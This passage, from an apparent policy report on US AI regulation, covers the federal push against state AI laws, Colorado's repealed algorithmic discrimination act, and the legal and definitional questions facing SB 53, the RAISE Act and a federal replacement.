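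One of those attempts was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Governor Polis supported it, according to EPIC, while 40 attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, the defendant in xAI's lawsuit. The administration kept up the pressure after Colorado replaced its 2024 act. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Mills reported in October that there was still no federal AI law.

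The objection to "discriminatory ideology" is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because neither law sets rules for how developers treat different groups. A challenge based on interstate commerce seems more plausible. A lab might argue that no single state should set reporting rules for a product offered nationwide. The states could answer that the burden is modest because one document satisfies all of them.

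A federal law could replace the state triggers without clarifying them. Anthropic's federal proposal, for example, also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. If Congress adopted it, labs would have a single national duty but would still be uncertain which updates trigger it.
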